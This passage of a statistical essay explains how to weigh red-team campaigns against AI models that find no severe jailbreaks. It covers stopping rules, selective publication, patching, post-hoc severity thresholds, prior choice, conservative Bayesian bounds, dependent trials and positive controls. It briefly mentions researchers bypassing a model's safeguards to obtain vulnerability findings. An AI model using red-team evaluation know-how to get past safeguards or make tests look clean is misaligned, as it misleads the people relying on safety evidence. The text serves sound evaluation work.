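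The dispute is more serious for positive claims. Tokdar describes a scientist who tests for an effect after 100 observations and, if the result is not significant at the 5% level, collects another 100 and tests again. This raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 8%. Berger and Wolpert discuss an extreme version in which the scientist continues until the average is a chosen number of standard errors from zero, which will eventually happen even if the true effect is zero. They answer that a Bayesian who thinks zero is a real possibility should give it its own prior probability. Suppose that probability is one half, and the rest of the prior is a normal distribution around zero with a variance of 10 (where single observations have a variance of 1). If the scientist stops after 10,000 observations with an average three standard errors from zero, the posterior probability of no effect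 is still about 78%.

Stopping does matter if it depends on information missing from the record. In another of Berger and Wolpert's examples, observations arrive about once a second if θ is 0.49 and about once an hour if θ is 0.51, and the experiment ends at the first arrival after one minute. An analyst who receives 60 observations needs to know whether they took one minute or 60 hours. Adding the arrival times to the data solves the problem.

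A red-team manager could create the same problem by ending a campaign whenever the testers report a promising lead. If severe jailbreaks always come from such leads, the campaign will never record one, however high θ is. The data should include the leads, and (1 − θ)ⁿ is the wrong likelihood if they are left out. A reader of a system card can ask how long the campaign was meant to last, why it ended, and whether the testers were still pursuing any leads. Stopping because the budget ran out on schedule doesn't bias the result, but stopping early just after a near miss might.

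### Selective publication

Let A = (1 − θ)ⁿ be the probability that a campaign finds nothing severe. Suppose the developer always publishes a null result but publishes a find only with probability s. Out of all campaigns, a fraction A lead to a published null and a fraction s(1 − A) to a published find. The probability that a published result is a null is therefore:

P(null | published) = A / (A + s(1 − A))

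The table gives this probability for campaigns of 100 trials.

| Severe-failure rate θ | All finds published (s = 1) | Half published (s = 0.5) | One in ten published (s = 0.1) | None published (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.056 | 1 |

If the developer publishes every find, a null result is about 2.5 times as probable at a rate of 0.1% as at 1%. If it publishes one find in ten, the ratio is only about 1.2, although the null is still good evidence against a rate of 5%. If it publishes no finds, every published result is a null, so this one is no evidence about the rate.

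This formula is the right likelihood if a result was certain to be published eventually. For example, a developer might withhold each find and commission another campaign on the same unchanged model until it had a result it was willing to publish. The formula would be wrong for a reader who knew that there had been exactly one campaign and would have noticed if its result never appeared. In the earlier example of 100 models, suppressing all 12 finds would still leave 88 published nulls, of which 8 came from models with a severe jailbreak. The posterior would still be 9%, because a suppressed find would leave no published result to mistake for a null. An assessor therefore needs to know how many campaigns there were as well as the result of the published one.

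Scientific journals that publish only significant results cause the same problem. Berger and Wolpert say that it is not at all clear how to analyse such data, but that nobody can ignore the selection. In practice s is unknown, so an assessor can try several values to see how much the conclusion changes.

Jailbreaks found by outsiders may also go unpublished. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes the bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, cannot see the rubric the company uses to grade their submissions, and need the company's express consent to disclose anything outside the programme. These rules let the developer decide which jailbreaks the public hears about, though there are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak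 secret.

A developer can say how many failures it found without describing them. The reader of a system card could ask how many campaigns were run on the model, including unfinished and unpublished ones, how many severe reports came from outsiders, and whether the contractors were free to publish their own conclusions. A card that reports awkward findings is some evidence that s is above zero. The Fable 5.1 card reported 11 candidate breaks, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic had concluded that none of them violated its policy.

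### Patching and retesting

Developers often fix the failures their testers find. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and tests again. This is good engineering, but the campaign then covers several systems, each with its own θ.

Suppose testers make 900 attempts, the last of which produces a severe jailbreak. The developer fixes it, and another 100 attempts find nothing. Only those 100 attempts test the final system directly, and the probability that they all find nothing is (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰. If θ is 1%, that probability is 37%, so the rate could easily be that high. Someone who counted all 1,000 attempts as a single null result would calculate a probability of about 0.004% and wrongly rule out a rate of 1%.

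The earlier attempts still help with the prior for the final system, but how much depends on what the patch changed. If it only blocked one narrow technique, the other 899 attempts remain informative about the rest of the system. If the developer retrained the model, those attempts are less relevant, and the retraining may have introduced new weaknesses.

Engineers use reliability-growth models to make this kind of judgement. A simple version assumes that the system starts with N hidden faults, that each has the same small chance φ of causing a failure in any trial, and that every fix removes one. After i fixes, the failure rate is approximately (N − i)φ. If the first find took 10 attempts, the second 50 and the third 300, that would be a sign under this model that few faults were left. Jailbreaks fit these assumptions poorly, because some are much easier to find than others and testers find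 the easy ones first. A long gap between finds may therefore mean that the team has run out of ideas while other kinds of jailbreak remain.

Experience with other models can also inform the prior. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40 in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). It also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Safeguards can evidently improve a lot in a short time, but an assessor should be slow to assume that the latest patch removed all remaining jailbreaks.

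Retesting can also produce a null result by luck. Suppose θ is 1%, the patches do nothing, and the developer runs a new campaign of 100 attempts after each patch. Each campaign has a 37% chance of finding nothing, so the chance of at least one null within five campaigns is about 90%. If the developer stops at the first null and publishes only that campaign, readers don't see any earlier finds. If the developer published every campaign, readers could weigh the earlier finds according to how much they trust the patches.

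The reader of a system card should look for the date of the last change to the model or its safeguards, and for the number and kind of attempts made since then. Replaying the old jailbreak shows whether the patch stops it, but only a fresh search provides much evidence about other jailbreaks. The tested version may also differ from the released one for other reasons. OpenAI gave UK AISI non-public prototypes of its safeguards and switched off some protections so that the testers could examine individual components. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the results do not directly measure θ for the released version.

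### Thresholds chosen after the worst finding

If the developer fixes c before the campaign, the probability that n independent findings all score below c is F(c)ⁿ. If the developer instead sets c just above the worst finding after seeing the results, the statement "nothing reached c" has probability 1 for every F, so it provides no evidence about F.

A developer whose worst finding was rated Medium could announce that it had no High findings, and one whose worst finding was rated High could announce that it had no Critical findings. Readers who knew that a developer always chose its wording this way would learn from "no Critical findings" that there had been a High one, but other readers would probably take the statement as good news.

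The same thing can happen without a change of wording if the developer redefines a level. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a scoring rule defines the event it counts, so a stricter rule gives a higher failure rate for the same model. Kaur also notes that rescoring or reformatting the results can never add evidence.

The remedy is to publish the worst finding, because its likelihood does not depend on where anyone later sets the threshold. Suppose a campaign produces 20 failures whose severity follows the exponential distribution from the five-score example, and the worst scores 9. Someone then sets the threshold at 10. If the report says only that all 20 scored below 10, that result is most probable if failures never reach 10. The likelihood of a worst score of exactly 9 is 20 × λe^(−9λ) × (1 − e^(−9λ))¹⁹, because any of the 20 could be the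 worst and the other 19 must score lower. It peaks at a λ of about 0.37, which gives each failure a 2.5% chance of reaching 10. At that rate, another 20 failures would have about a 39% chance of including at least one score of 10 or more.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale appeared after a publicly known bypass. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic, the US government issued an export control directive three days later, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic published the draft scale when it redeployed the model. Readers should therefore be more careful about applying the scale to Fable 5 than to later models, since the draft was already public when the Fable 5.1 card came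 out in September. The timing does not show that anyone designed the levels around the Amazon finding.

A reader can ask when the developer defined "severe", whether it has changed that definition since testing began, and what the worst finding was. If the details are too dangerous to publish, the developer could give the finding's score on each axis and describe in general terms what the jailbreak made possible. Readers who prefer a lower threshold could then apply it. This would also help when people disagree about whether something counts as a jailbreak, as they did after Fable 5's launch.

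## Choose a prior and compute the posterior from zero severe failures

The calculations below assume that the developer fixed the threshold in advance, tested the version it released and published every campaign. They also assume that the trials are independent and that the testers missed nothing severe (d = 1), so the likelihood of n trials without a severe failure is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Most of the calculations use n = 6,500, roughly the number of requests Trajectory Labs sent to Fable 5.1. Those requests were not independent, so these calculations overstate the strength of the campaign's evidence.

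### The rule of three

One way to limit θ is to find the rate at which a null result would have been only 5% likely. Setting (1 − θ)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for θ gives:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 6,500, the 95% upper confidence limit is 4.6 in 10,000. At any higher rate, a campaign of this length would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no severe failures.

For small θ, the limit is about 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − θ is close to −θ, so the equation becomes nθ = 3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons reporting operations without a death or complication, and recommended it for n above 30. At n = 30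 the rule gives 10% and the exact formula 9.5%, and at n = 6,500 the two differ by less than 0.2%.

### Beta priors

The rule of three uses no prior, but a Bayesian assessor needs one. The usual choice for an unknown probability is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1)(1 − θ)^(b−1). Multiplying this by (1 − θ)ⁿ changes only the second exponent, so a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a, b + n) posterior with a mean of a/(a + b + n). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain that the prior is equivalent to a + b earlier trials, a of which were failures.

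With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, so it treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After a null result, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds θ is (1 − θ)^(n+1), so the 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)). This equals the confidence limit for a campaign with one more trial. For n = 6,500, it is again 4.6 in 10,000.

Jeffreys' prior has a = b = ½. Harold Jeffreys designed it to give the same answer whether the analyst works with θ or with a function of θ such as its logarithm. It puts more probability near 0 and near 1 than the uniform prior does. The null result nearly eliminates the probability near 1 but keeps the extra probability near 0, so the 95% limit is 3.0 in 10,000, about a third lower than with the uniform prior.

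Statisticians call both priors noninformative because they are meant to have little effect on the result. The match between the uniform prior and the rule of three is somewhat unusual. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) reports that only one other common noninformative prior agrees with the rule, and that no other popular frequentist method leads to it.

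### Confidence limits and posterior probabilities

The confidence limit and the uniform prior's limit are almost the same number, but they mean different things. As in Pratt's voltmeter story, the 95% in a confidence limit describes the method, which sets the limit too low in at most 5% of uses. A posterior limit describes this one system, because θ has a 95% probability of lying below it, given the prior and the record.

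The two can differ widely. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 models have a severe-failure rate of 5 in 10,000, just above the confidence limit of 4.6 in 10,000, and the other 10 have a rate of zero. Each model goes through 6,500 trials. A model with the higher rate has a 3.9% chance of a null result, so about 38 of the 990 get one, as do all 10 models with a rate of zero. The method achieves its stated coverage, because its limit was too low for only 38 of the 1,000 models. But those 38 are among only 48 models with a null result, so for an assessor who sees a null result, the posterior probability that θ exceeds the limit is 79%.

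An assessor who reads "95% confidence" as "95% probable" is in effect using a uniform prior, probably without considering whether that prior is reasonable.

### How much the prior decides

A campaign of 6,500 trials has a 0.15% chance of a null result if θ is 1 in 1,000. The chance is 52% if θ is 1 in 10,000, 94% if it is 1 in 100,000 and 99% if it is 1 in 1,000,000. A null result is therefore strong evidence against rates of 1 in 1,000 or more, but it barely distinguishes between rates below 1 in 100,000. The relative probabilities of those low rates will be nearly the same in the posterior as in the assessor's prior.

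Winkler and colleagues show the effect with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The standard contrast agent that radiologists inject causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on its risk. A uniform prior gives almost the same limit, but the limit approaches zero as a and b fall together from 1 towards 0. Someone might call any of these priors noninformative.

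They also object that such priors are unrealistic, because each gives a 50% probability to a risk above one half, which no doctor would believe about a contrast agent. The objection is just as strong for jailbreaks. Under a uniform prior, there is a 99% chance, before any testing, that more than one request in 100 produces a severe failure. A developer who believed that would have little reason to hire testers.

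They instead ask the assessor for two numbers and fit a Beta distribution to them. Suppose a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, with an average risk of 0.15%, and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. The fitted prior is Beta(0.042, 27.96). After 167 patients without a reaction, the average risk falls to 0.022% and the 95% upper limit falls to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit given by the rule of three.

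This is better than pretending to know nothing, but an assessor should be suspicious of how far the average fell. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients. Such weak evidence cut the average to a seventh because the fitted curve gives roughly even odds that the risk is below one in several hundred million. The doctor never stated those odds. They came from the Beta formula, which determined most of the prior because the doctor gave only two numbers.

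A red-team assessor has less to go on than the doctor, who at least knew the old agent's record. Unless somebody has measured the rate of severe failures in a comparable model, the assessor has no obvious average to start from.

### A separate probability for "impossible"

A Beta prior gives no probability to θ being exactly zero. An assessor may think that a severe failure really could be impossible, perhaps because the model lacks the necessary skill, and can set aside some probability for that. If this probability is 0.5, the posterior is:

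P(θ = 0 | null result) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × L)

Here L is the chance of a null result if severe failures are possible, averaged over the rest of the prior.

If the other half of the prior is uniform, L is 1/(n + 1), or 1 in 6,501, and the posterior probability of impossibility is 0.9998. The probability is this high because the uniform prior describes the alternative poorly. It puts almost all its weight on failure rates so high that 6,500 trials would almost certainly reveal a failure, so finding none strongly favors impossibility over this alternative.

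Now suppose the other half is log-uniform from 10⁻⁸ to 1, so each factor of ten gets the same probability. A rate between one in a million and one in 100,000 is then as likely as one between 10% and 100%. About half of this probability lies at rates too low for the campaign to detect, so L is 0.49 and the posterior probability of impossibility is only 0.67.

Even the lower end of the spread affects the result, although no campaign could distinguish 10⁻⁸ from zero. Starting the spread at 10⁻⁶ gives 0.76, and starting it at 10⁻¹² gives 0.60. Someone could therefore report a high probability that severe jailbreaks are impossible by choosing the spread, without running another test. The log-uniform spread is more sensible for failures that everyone expects to be rare. For safeguards, the starting probability of 0.5 is also generous, because UK AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

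### The next million trials

A posterior also gives the chance that future trials will be free of severe failures. If θ were known, the chance of N such trials in a row would be (1 − θ)^N. Since it is not, the assessor averages this over the posterior. With a uniform prior the average is:

P(next N trials clean | n clean trials) = (n + 1) / (n + N + 1)

For N = 1, this formula is Laplace's rule of succession. The probability of seeing no severe failure is almost exactly one half over another 6,500 trials and 0.65% over another million.

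The table compares the priors discussed so far, all updated on the same 6,500 trials.

| Prior | 95% upper limit on θ | Chance that the next million trials are clean |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.6 in 10,000 | 0.65% |
| Jeffreys | 3.0 in 10,000 | 8% |
| Log-uniform from 10⁻⁸ to 1 | 0.9 in 10,000 | 44% |
| Half on zero, half log-uniform | 0.3 in 10,000 | 82% |
| Half on zero, half uniform | 0 | 99.98% |

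The first four limits are all below 5 in 10,000, so a reader who cares only whether θ is below 1 in 1,000 can largely ignore the choice of prior. The forecasts in the last column range from near-certain failure to near-certain safety because they depend on rates around one in a million, about which 6,500 trials provide almost no information. They also apply only to a million more trials drawn in the same way, with requests from red-teamers rather than customers.

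Tuyl and colleagues also note that some people misread the rule of three to mean that a second experiment of the same size will produce at most three events. The rule limits the average number of events, and the actual number can exceed that average. With a uniform prior and a large n, the chance of exactly k severe failures in the next n trials is about 1/2^(k+1). The chance of at most three is then 93.75%, just short of 95%, and the chance of at most four is 96.9%. Tuyl and colleagues propose a "rule of four" for predicting the number of events in the second experiment.

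The best summary of the posterior depends on the calculation it will be used in. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. One of the disorders screened for affected about one baby in 250,000, and her chance of having it depended heavily on the test's false-positive rate. Using the rule of three's upper limit for that rate in Bayes' rule gave a chance of about 2%. Using the posterior mean, 1 in 14,000, gave about 5%, and using the observed rate of zero would have made the disorder certain. The higher estimate of the false-positive rate made a dangerous disorder look less likely, so it was not the cautious choice here.

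Upper limits are also a poor way to compare models. A new model with 500 clean trials has a limit of 0.6%, and an older one with 6,500 has a limit of about 0.05%. The new model looks 13 times as dangerous only because testers have run fewer trials on it.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Software engineers worked on this problem decades before anyone red-teamed a language model. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, gave formulas that combine random test results with a prior and information about which inputs the software will receive.

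In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the limits of such methods. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate from testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could then validate such figures for complex software, even by combining testing with other kinds of evidence.

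If test results alone cannot support the conclusion, it has to rest partly on the prior, but standard priors are hard to defend when the data contain no failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) make this point about underwater robots in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*. Engineers redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the earlier data obsolete, so the data for the current design never include such a failure. Convenient families such as the Beta are reasonable when there is enough data to outweigh the prior, but here there is too little.

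*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proposed a method that Zhao and colleagues, among others, have since developed as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that is least favourable to the claim, and reports the result under that prior.

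Their motivating case was Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Its software-based protection system was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, after a review showed that the plant's wider safety case could tolerate that rate. Some participants in the discussion seemed to reason that an expert who is very sure of a strong claim can treat a much weaker one as certain.

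Bishop and colleagues tested this reasoning on the worst-case prior. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, and proposes one in 1,000 as a safe figure. The expert hasn't said anything about the remaining 1%, so in the worst case that 1% is the probability that the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or just over 1%, which is ten times the proposed figure. Only a long run of successful operation can rule out the worst case.

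### The guaranteed confidence after a null result

For a red-team campaign, suppose the assessor is willing to say only that θ is at most ε with probability φ. The claim is that θ is at most b, where b is larger than ε. The worst prior follows from two choices:

1. The probability φ belongs somewhere between 0 and ε. A null result supports low rates most, so the least favourable place is the top of this range, at ε.
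2. The remaining 1 − φ belongs somewhere above ε. Putting it between ε and b would help the claim, and putting it far above b would let the null result eliminate it. The least favourable place is just above b, where the claim is false but a null result is still as likely as possible.

Bayes' rule then gives the lowest posterior probability that any prior consistent with the stated belief could produce:

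guaranteed P(θ ≤ b | null result) = φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The table shows this guarantee for ε = 1 in 10,000 and b = 1 in 1,000. The middle column uses 520 trials, the number of prompts in AdvBench, a public test set that Kaur uses as an example.

| Prior probability φ that θ ≤ 1 in 10,000 | No trials | 520 clean trials | 6,500 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 15% | 97% |
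| 0.5 | 50% | 61% | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 93.5% | 99.97% |

With 520 trials, the guarantee mostly reflects the assessor's original opinion. With 6,500, it depends mostly on the trial results. Even a sceptic who started at 10% ends up at 97%, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 would very probably have produced a severe failure in that many trials. For a claim of 2 in 10,000, an assessor who starts at 90% reaches only about 94.5%.

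The guarantee also shows which claims a campaign can never support. If b equals ε, the guarantee stays at φ however many trials are clean, and if b is below ε, it is zero. For example, an assessor who is 90% sure that θ is below 1 in 10,000 has said nothing about whether it is below 1 in 100,000. The worst prior therefore puts no probability below 1 in 100,000, and no amount of clean data can change that. To use a null result in support of such a low rate, the assessor would first need a reason from outside the campaign to believe that the rate is possible, and some idea of how likely it is.

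Choosing φ still requires judgement, but the method makes that judgement visible. A reader can disagree with "90% sure that θ is below 1 in 10,000" much more easily than with "Beta(0.042, 27.96)".

### Worst priors for different claims

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use the method to derive the lowest probability that the next m demands will all succeed. In one comparison, they start with a uniform prior, under which 4,602 successful demands are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 will succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. An assessor who will commit to nothing more needs 46,861 successful demands to make the same forecast. The uniform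 prior's smooth shape within those ranges, for which nobody had any evidence, therefore reduced the number of tests required by about 42,000.

They stress that whether a prior is conservative depends on the claim being made. For a bound on θ, the most conservative prior places the doubtful probability just above b. For a forecast, it places that probability at a rate low enough for the campaign to find no severe failures but high enough to cause some later.

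Suppose the earlier assessor's only belief is that there is a 0.5 probability that severe failures are impossible, and the other half of the prior could be anywhere. After 6,500 clean trials, the worst prior puts that half at a rate of about 6 in a million. A system with that rate has a 96% chance of passing the campaign and almost no chance of getting through another million trials without a severe failure. The guaranteed chance that the next million trials are clean is therefore 51%, whereas the uniform spread gave 99.98%. The guaranteed probability that severe failures are impossible stays at 0.5, because the other half could lie at a rate too low for any campaign to detect.

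### Doubts about independence

The guarantee depends on the likelihood being right, and so far the likelihood has assumed independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this assumption without rejecting it. In their model, a failure may make another failure more likely on the next trial. In the extreme case, every later trial repeats the first result, so a system with failure rate θ has a 1 − θ chance of completing a run of any length without failure.

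The assessor in the last row of the table, with φ = 0.9, might also put a 5% probability on the trials being positively dependent. The guaranteed probability that θ is below 1 in 1,000 is then about 91% after 520 clean trials. It peaks at about 93% after roughly 2,250, is back to 90% after 6,500, and falls to 11% after 50,000. A system with independent trials and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 50,000 trials without a failure, while a bad system whose trials all have the same outcome would still have a 99.9% chance.

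This is a worst case, and few assessors would take perfect dependence literally. But the reasoning is sound, because a surprisingly long run without failures can be a sign that something is wrong with the tests. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are too easy and failures that go undetected. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) had already addressed undetected failures in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, showing that extra testing may not raise confidence as high as desired without very strong assumptions about detection.

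The guarantee does not collapse in this way if the assessor has grounds for thinking that the system may be perfect. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao replace the belief that the failure rate is low with a belief that it is exactly zero. A perfect system passes every test, so the guarantee keeps rising and levels off, at about 95% for an assessor with φ = 0.9 and a 5% doubt about dependence. Salako and Zhao suggest this approach for nuclear protection software simple enough to be free of faults, but not for self-driving cars, which, like language models, rely on imperfect machine learning.

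The same paper finds that an assessor can sometimes be more confident after a few failures than after none. An isolated failure in a long run of successes rules out the most pessimistic explanation for the successes, which is that all the trials go the same way.

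## Estimate how likely the campaign was to find a severe failure

Most of the calculations from 6,500 clean trials assumed that the testers would have caught any severe failure and that the trials were independent. Real campaigns don't fully meet either assumption. A team could send a model 6,500 variations on a trick that stopped working years ago and truthfully report no severe failure, but that result would give no reason to think the model is safer. The strength of a null result as evidence depends on how likely the campaign was to find a severe failure if one existed.

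### Kaur's likelihood ratio

Kaur expresses this in a formula that compares two hypotheses: that a system's risk is elevated, and that it is acceptable. A testing procedure finds a severe failure with probability q1 in a system with elevated risk and q0 in an acceptable one. If n independent runs of the procedure all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]ⁿ

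The assessor multiplies the odds of elevated risk by this number. In the earlier example of 100 models, q1 was 0.6, q0 was 0 and there was one campaign, so the ratio was 0.4. A 20% probability is odds of 0.25, and multiplying by 0.4 gives odds of 0.1, or a probability of about 9%. Kaur also expresses the strength of evidence in bits, where each bit halves or doubles the odds.

For a fixed list of prompts, each prompt is one run. Kaur takes 520 clean prompts and compares a harm rate of 0.001 with a rate of 0.0005. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, or 0.38 bits, which would lower an assessor's probability from 50% to about 44%. A single clean campaign with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1 has a ratio of 1/9, or 3.17 bits, and would lower it from 50% to 10%. The list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that. Kaur chose these values of q1 and q0 as an illustration and did not measure them.

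A high q1 is not enough by itself. If q1 and q0 are both 0.9, the ratio is 1 and a null result provides no evidence. If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.85, five clean campaigns give 2.92 bits, less than one clean campaign would give if q0 were 0.1. q0 could easily be this close to q1 for jailbreaks. If "acceptable" means that a skilled team needs 500 hours to break the safeguards, a far longer campaign would probably break both acceptable and unacceptable systems.

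Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the most that a single result can move the odds under a fixed budget. For a list of prompts, the most reassuring result is no failures, so the ceiling on reassurance is the ratio for a clean run of the longest list the budget allows. In Kaur's example, the limit is 100,000 prompts, and even a clean run of that length cannot halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

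### The choice of hypotheses

These figures depend on the acceptable rate being half the elevated rate. The table varies only the acceptable rate, keeping the elevated rate at 0.001 and the number of clean prompts at 520.

| Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 0.95 |
| 0.0005 | 0.77 |
| 0.0001 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.59 |

Even against a perfect system, the ratio is only 0.59, and the boundary for 100,000 prompts falls only from 1.4 to 0.7 in 100,000. Kaur's conclusion about rare failures therefore still holds under a more favourable comparison. The boundary rises without limit as the two rates approach each other.

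Using a single elevated rate matters more. If "elevated" means any rate from 0.001 to 1, with each factor of ten equally likely, the ratio for 520 clean prompts against a rate of 0.0005 is about 0.1, because a clean run is strong evidence against the higher rates. Kaur's comparison puts all the probability of elevated risk at 0.001, the bottom of that range, which is the same pessimistic choice as in conservative Bayesian inference.

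Under this comparison, even finding a failure can be evidence for the lower of two rates. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts favors the lower rate, because the higher rate predicts about five failures and the lower one between two and three. This inference is correct for the failure rate, but one reproduced failure is still enough to show that the system can fail.

### What counts as one trial

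Kaur counts the Fable 5.1 record as one trial, though it could also be read as 74 or 6,500. When an expert sends a hundred requests and chooses each in light of the last answer, the requests are neither independent nor alike, so together they make one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different tester or random seed and carry nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting requests within a campaign as separate trials.

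A longer campaign has a higher q1 because a longer search is more likely to succeed. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours therefore count as one trial with an unpublished q1. The limit of 4.6 in 10,000 does not apply to that trial, though it would apply to 6,500 prompts drawn independently from a stated source. 10a Labs and Gray Swan ran separate campaigns, and an assessor could multiply in a ratio for each. But each campaign would need its own q1 and q0, and teams that know the same techniques tend to miss the same failures.

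Confusion about the unit also affects positive results. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of bad responses. Readers can therefore estimate the rate per prompt (between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence) but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

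Jailbreak studies make the same mistake when they compare methods. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The first figure came from the best of 392 responses to each harmful request and the second from a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so most of the difference could come from the number of attempts. For the same reason, 392 clean responses to a request are much stronger evidence than one.

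### Effective sample size

Fixed lists of prompts lie between the extremes of one trial and thousands. Test designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains the standard correction, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965. If n responses come in groups of m, the design effect and effective sample size are:

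design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here ρ is the intra-class correlation, the share of the total variation that lies between groups. All n responses count in full if ρ is 0, while each group counts as only one response if ρ is 1.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of whom language models name in their answers, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. With ρ at 0.258, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 responses carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, has about 45 variants of each question and a ρ of about 0.9, which makes it equivalent to about 130 independent questions. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) also found dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks.

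The design effect is only a rough guide when there are no failures. If testers send about 6,500 prompts in 74 groups of 88 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 9.7 and the effective sample size is about 670. This raises the 95% upper limit from 4.6 to about 45 in 10,000. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. That model gives a limit of about 19 in 10,000. The limits differ because the design effect describes how much an average varies, while the upper limit after a null result depends only on the chance of seeing no failures. Each group of 88 counts as about 9 independent prompts in the first calculation and about 22 in the second.

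Neither method can estimate ρ from a null result, because when every response is clean there is no variation within or between groups. The assessor has to take ρ from other data or try several values. These corrections also suit fixed lists of requests better than live campaigns, where testers choose each request after seeing earlier answers.

### Positive controls

Testers can estimate q1 directly by running the same procedure on a positive control, a system known to have the flaw, and seeing whether they find the flaw. Kaur says laboratories often build such systems but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

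A few controls do not establish a high q1. If the testers find the flaw in all of 10 independent controls, the 95% lower limit on q1 is only 74%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. They would need 29 finds in 29 controls to raise that limit to 90%. Because the likelihood ratio depends on the chance of a miss, lowering q1 from 90% to 74% raises the ratio from 0.11 to 0.29 when q0 is 0.1.

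A control also measures only the chance of finding that particular flaw. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) planted flaws in medical models and had a language model look for them without access to the models' internals. In one set of eight tests, each flaw reversed the effect of one patient characteristic on the prediction. The language model found seven of the eight flaws in all three of its runs and missed the other every time. The missed flaw changed the predictions for 18% of patients by an average of 0.58 on a logarithmic scale. One of the flaws it always found was similar in size, changing 24% of predictions by an average of 0.63.

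The average detection rate per run was therefore 7 in 8. If the runs had been independent, three of them would have found a flaw with that detection rate 99.8% of the time, but the second and third runs found nothing that the first had missed. A conventional audit script found the flaw that the language model missed, so in this case adding a different method helped more than repeating the same one.

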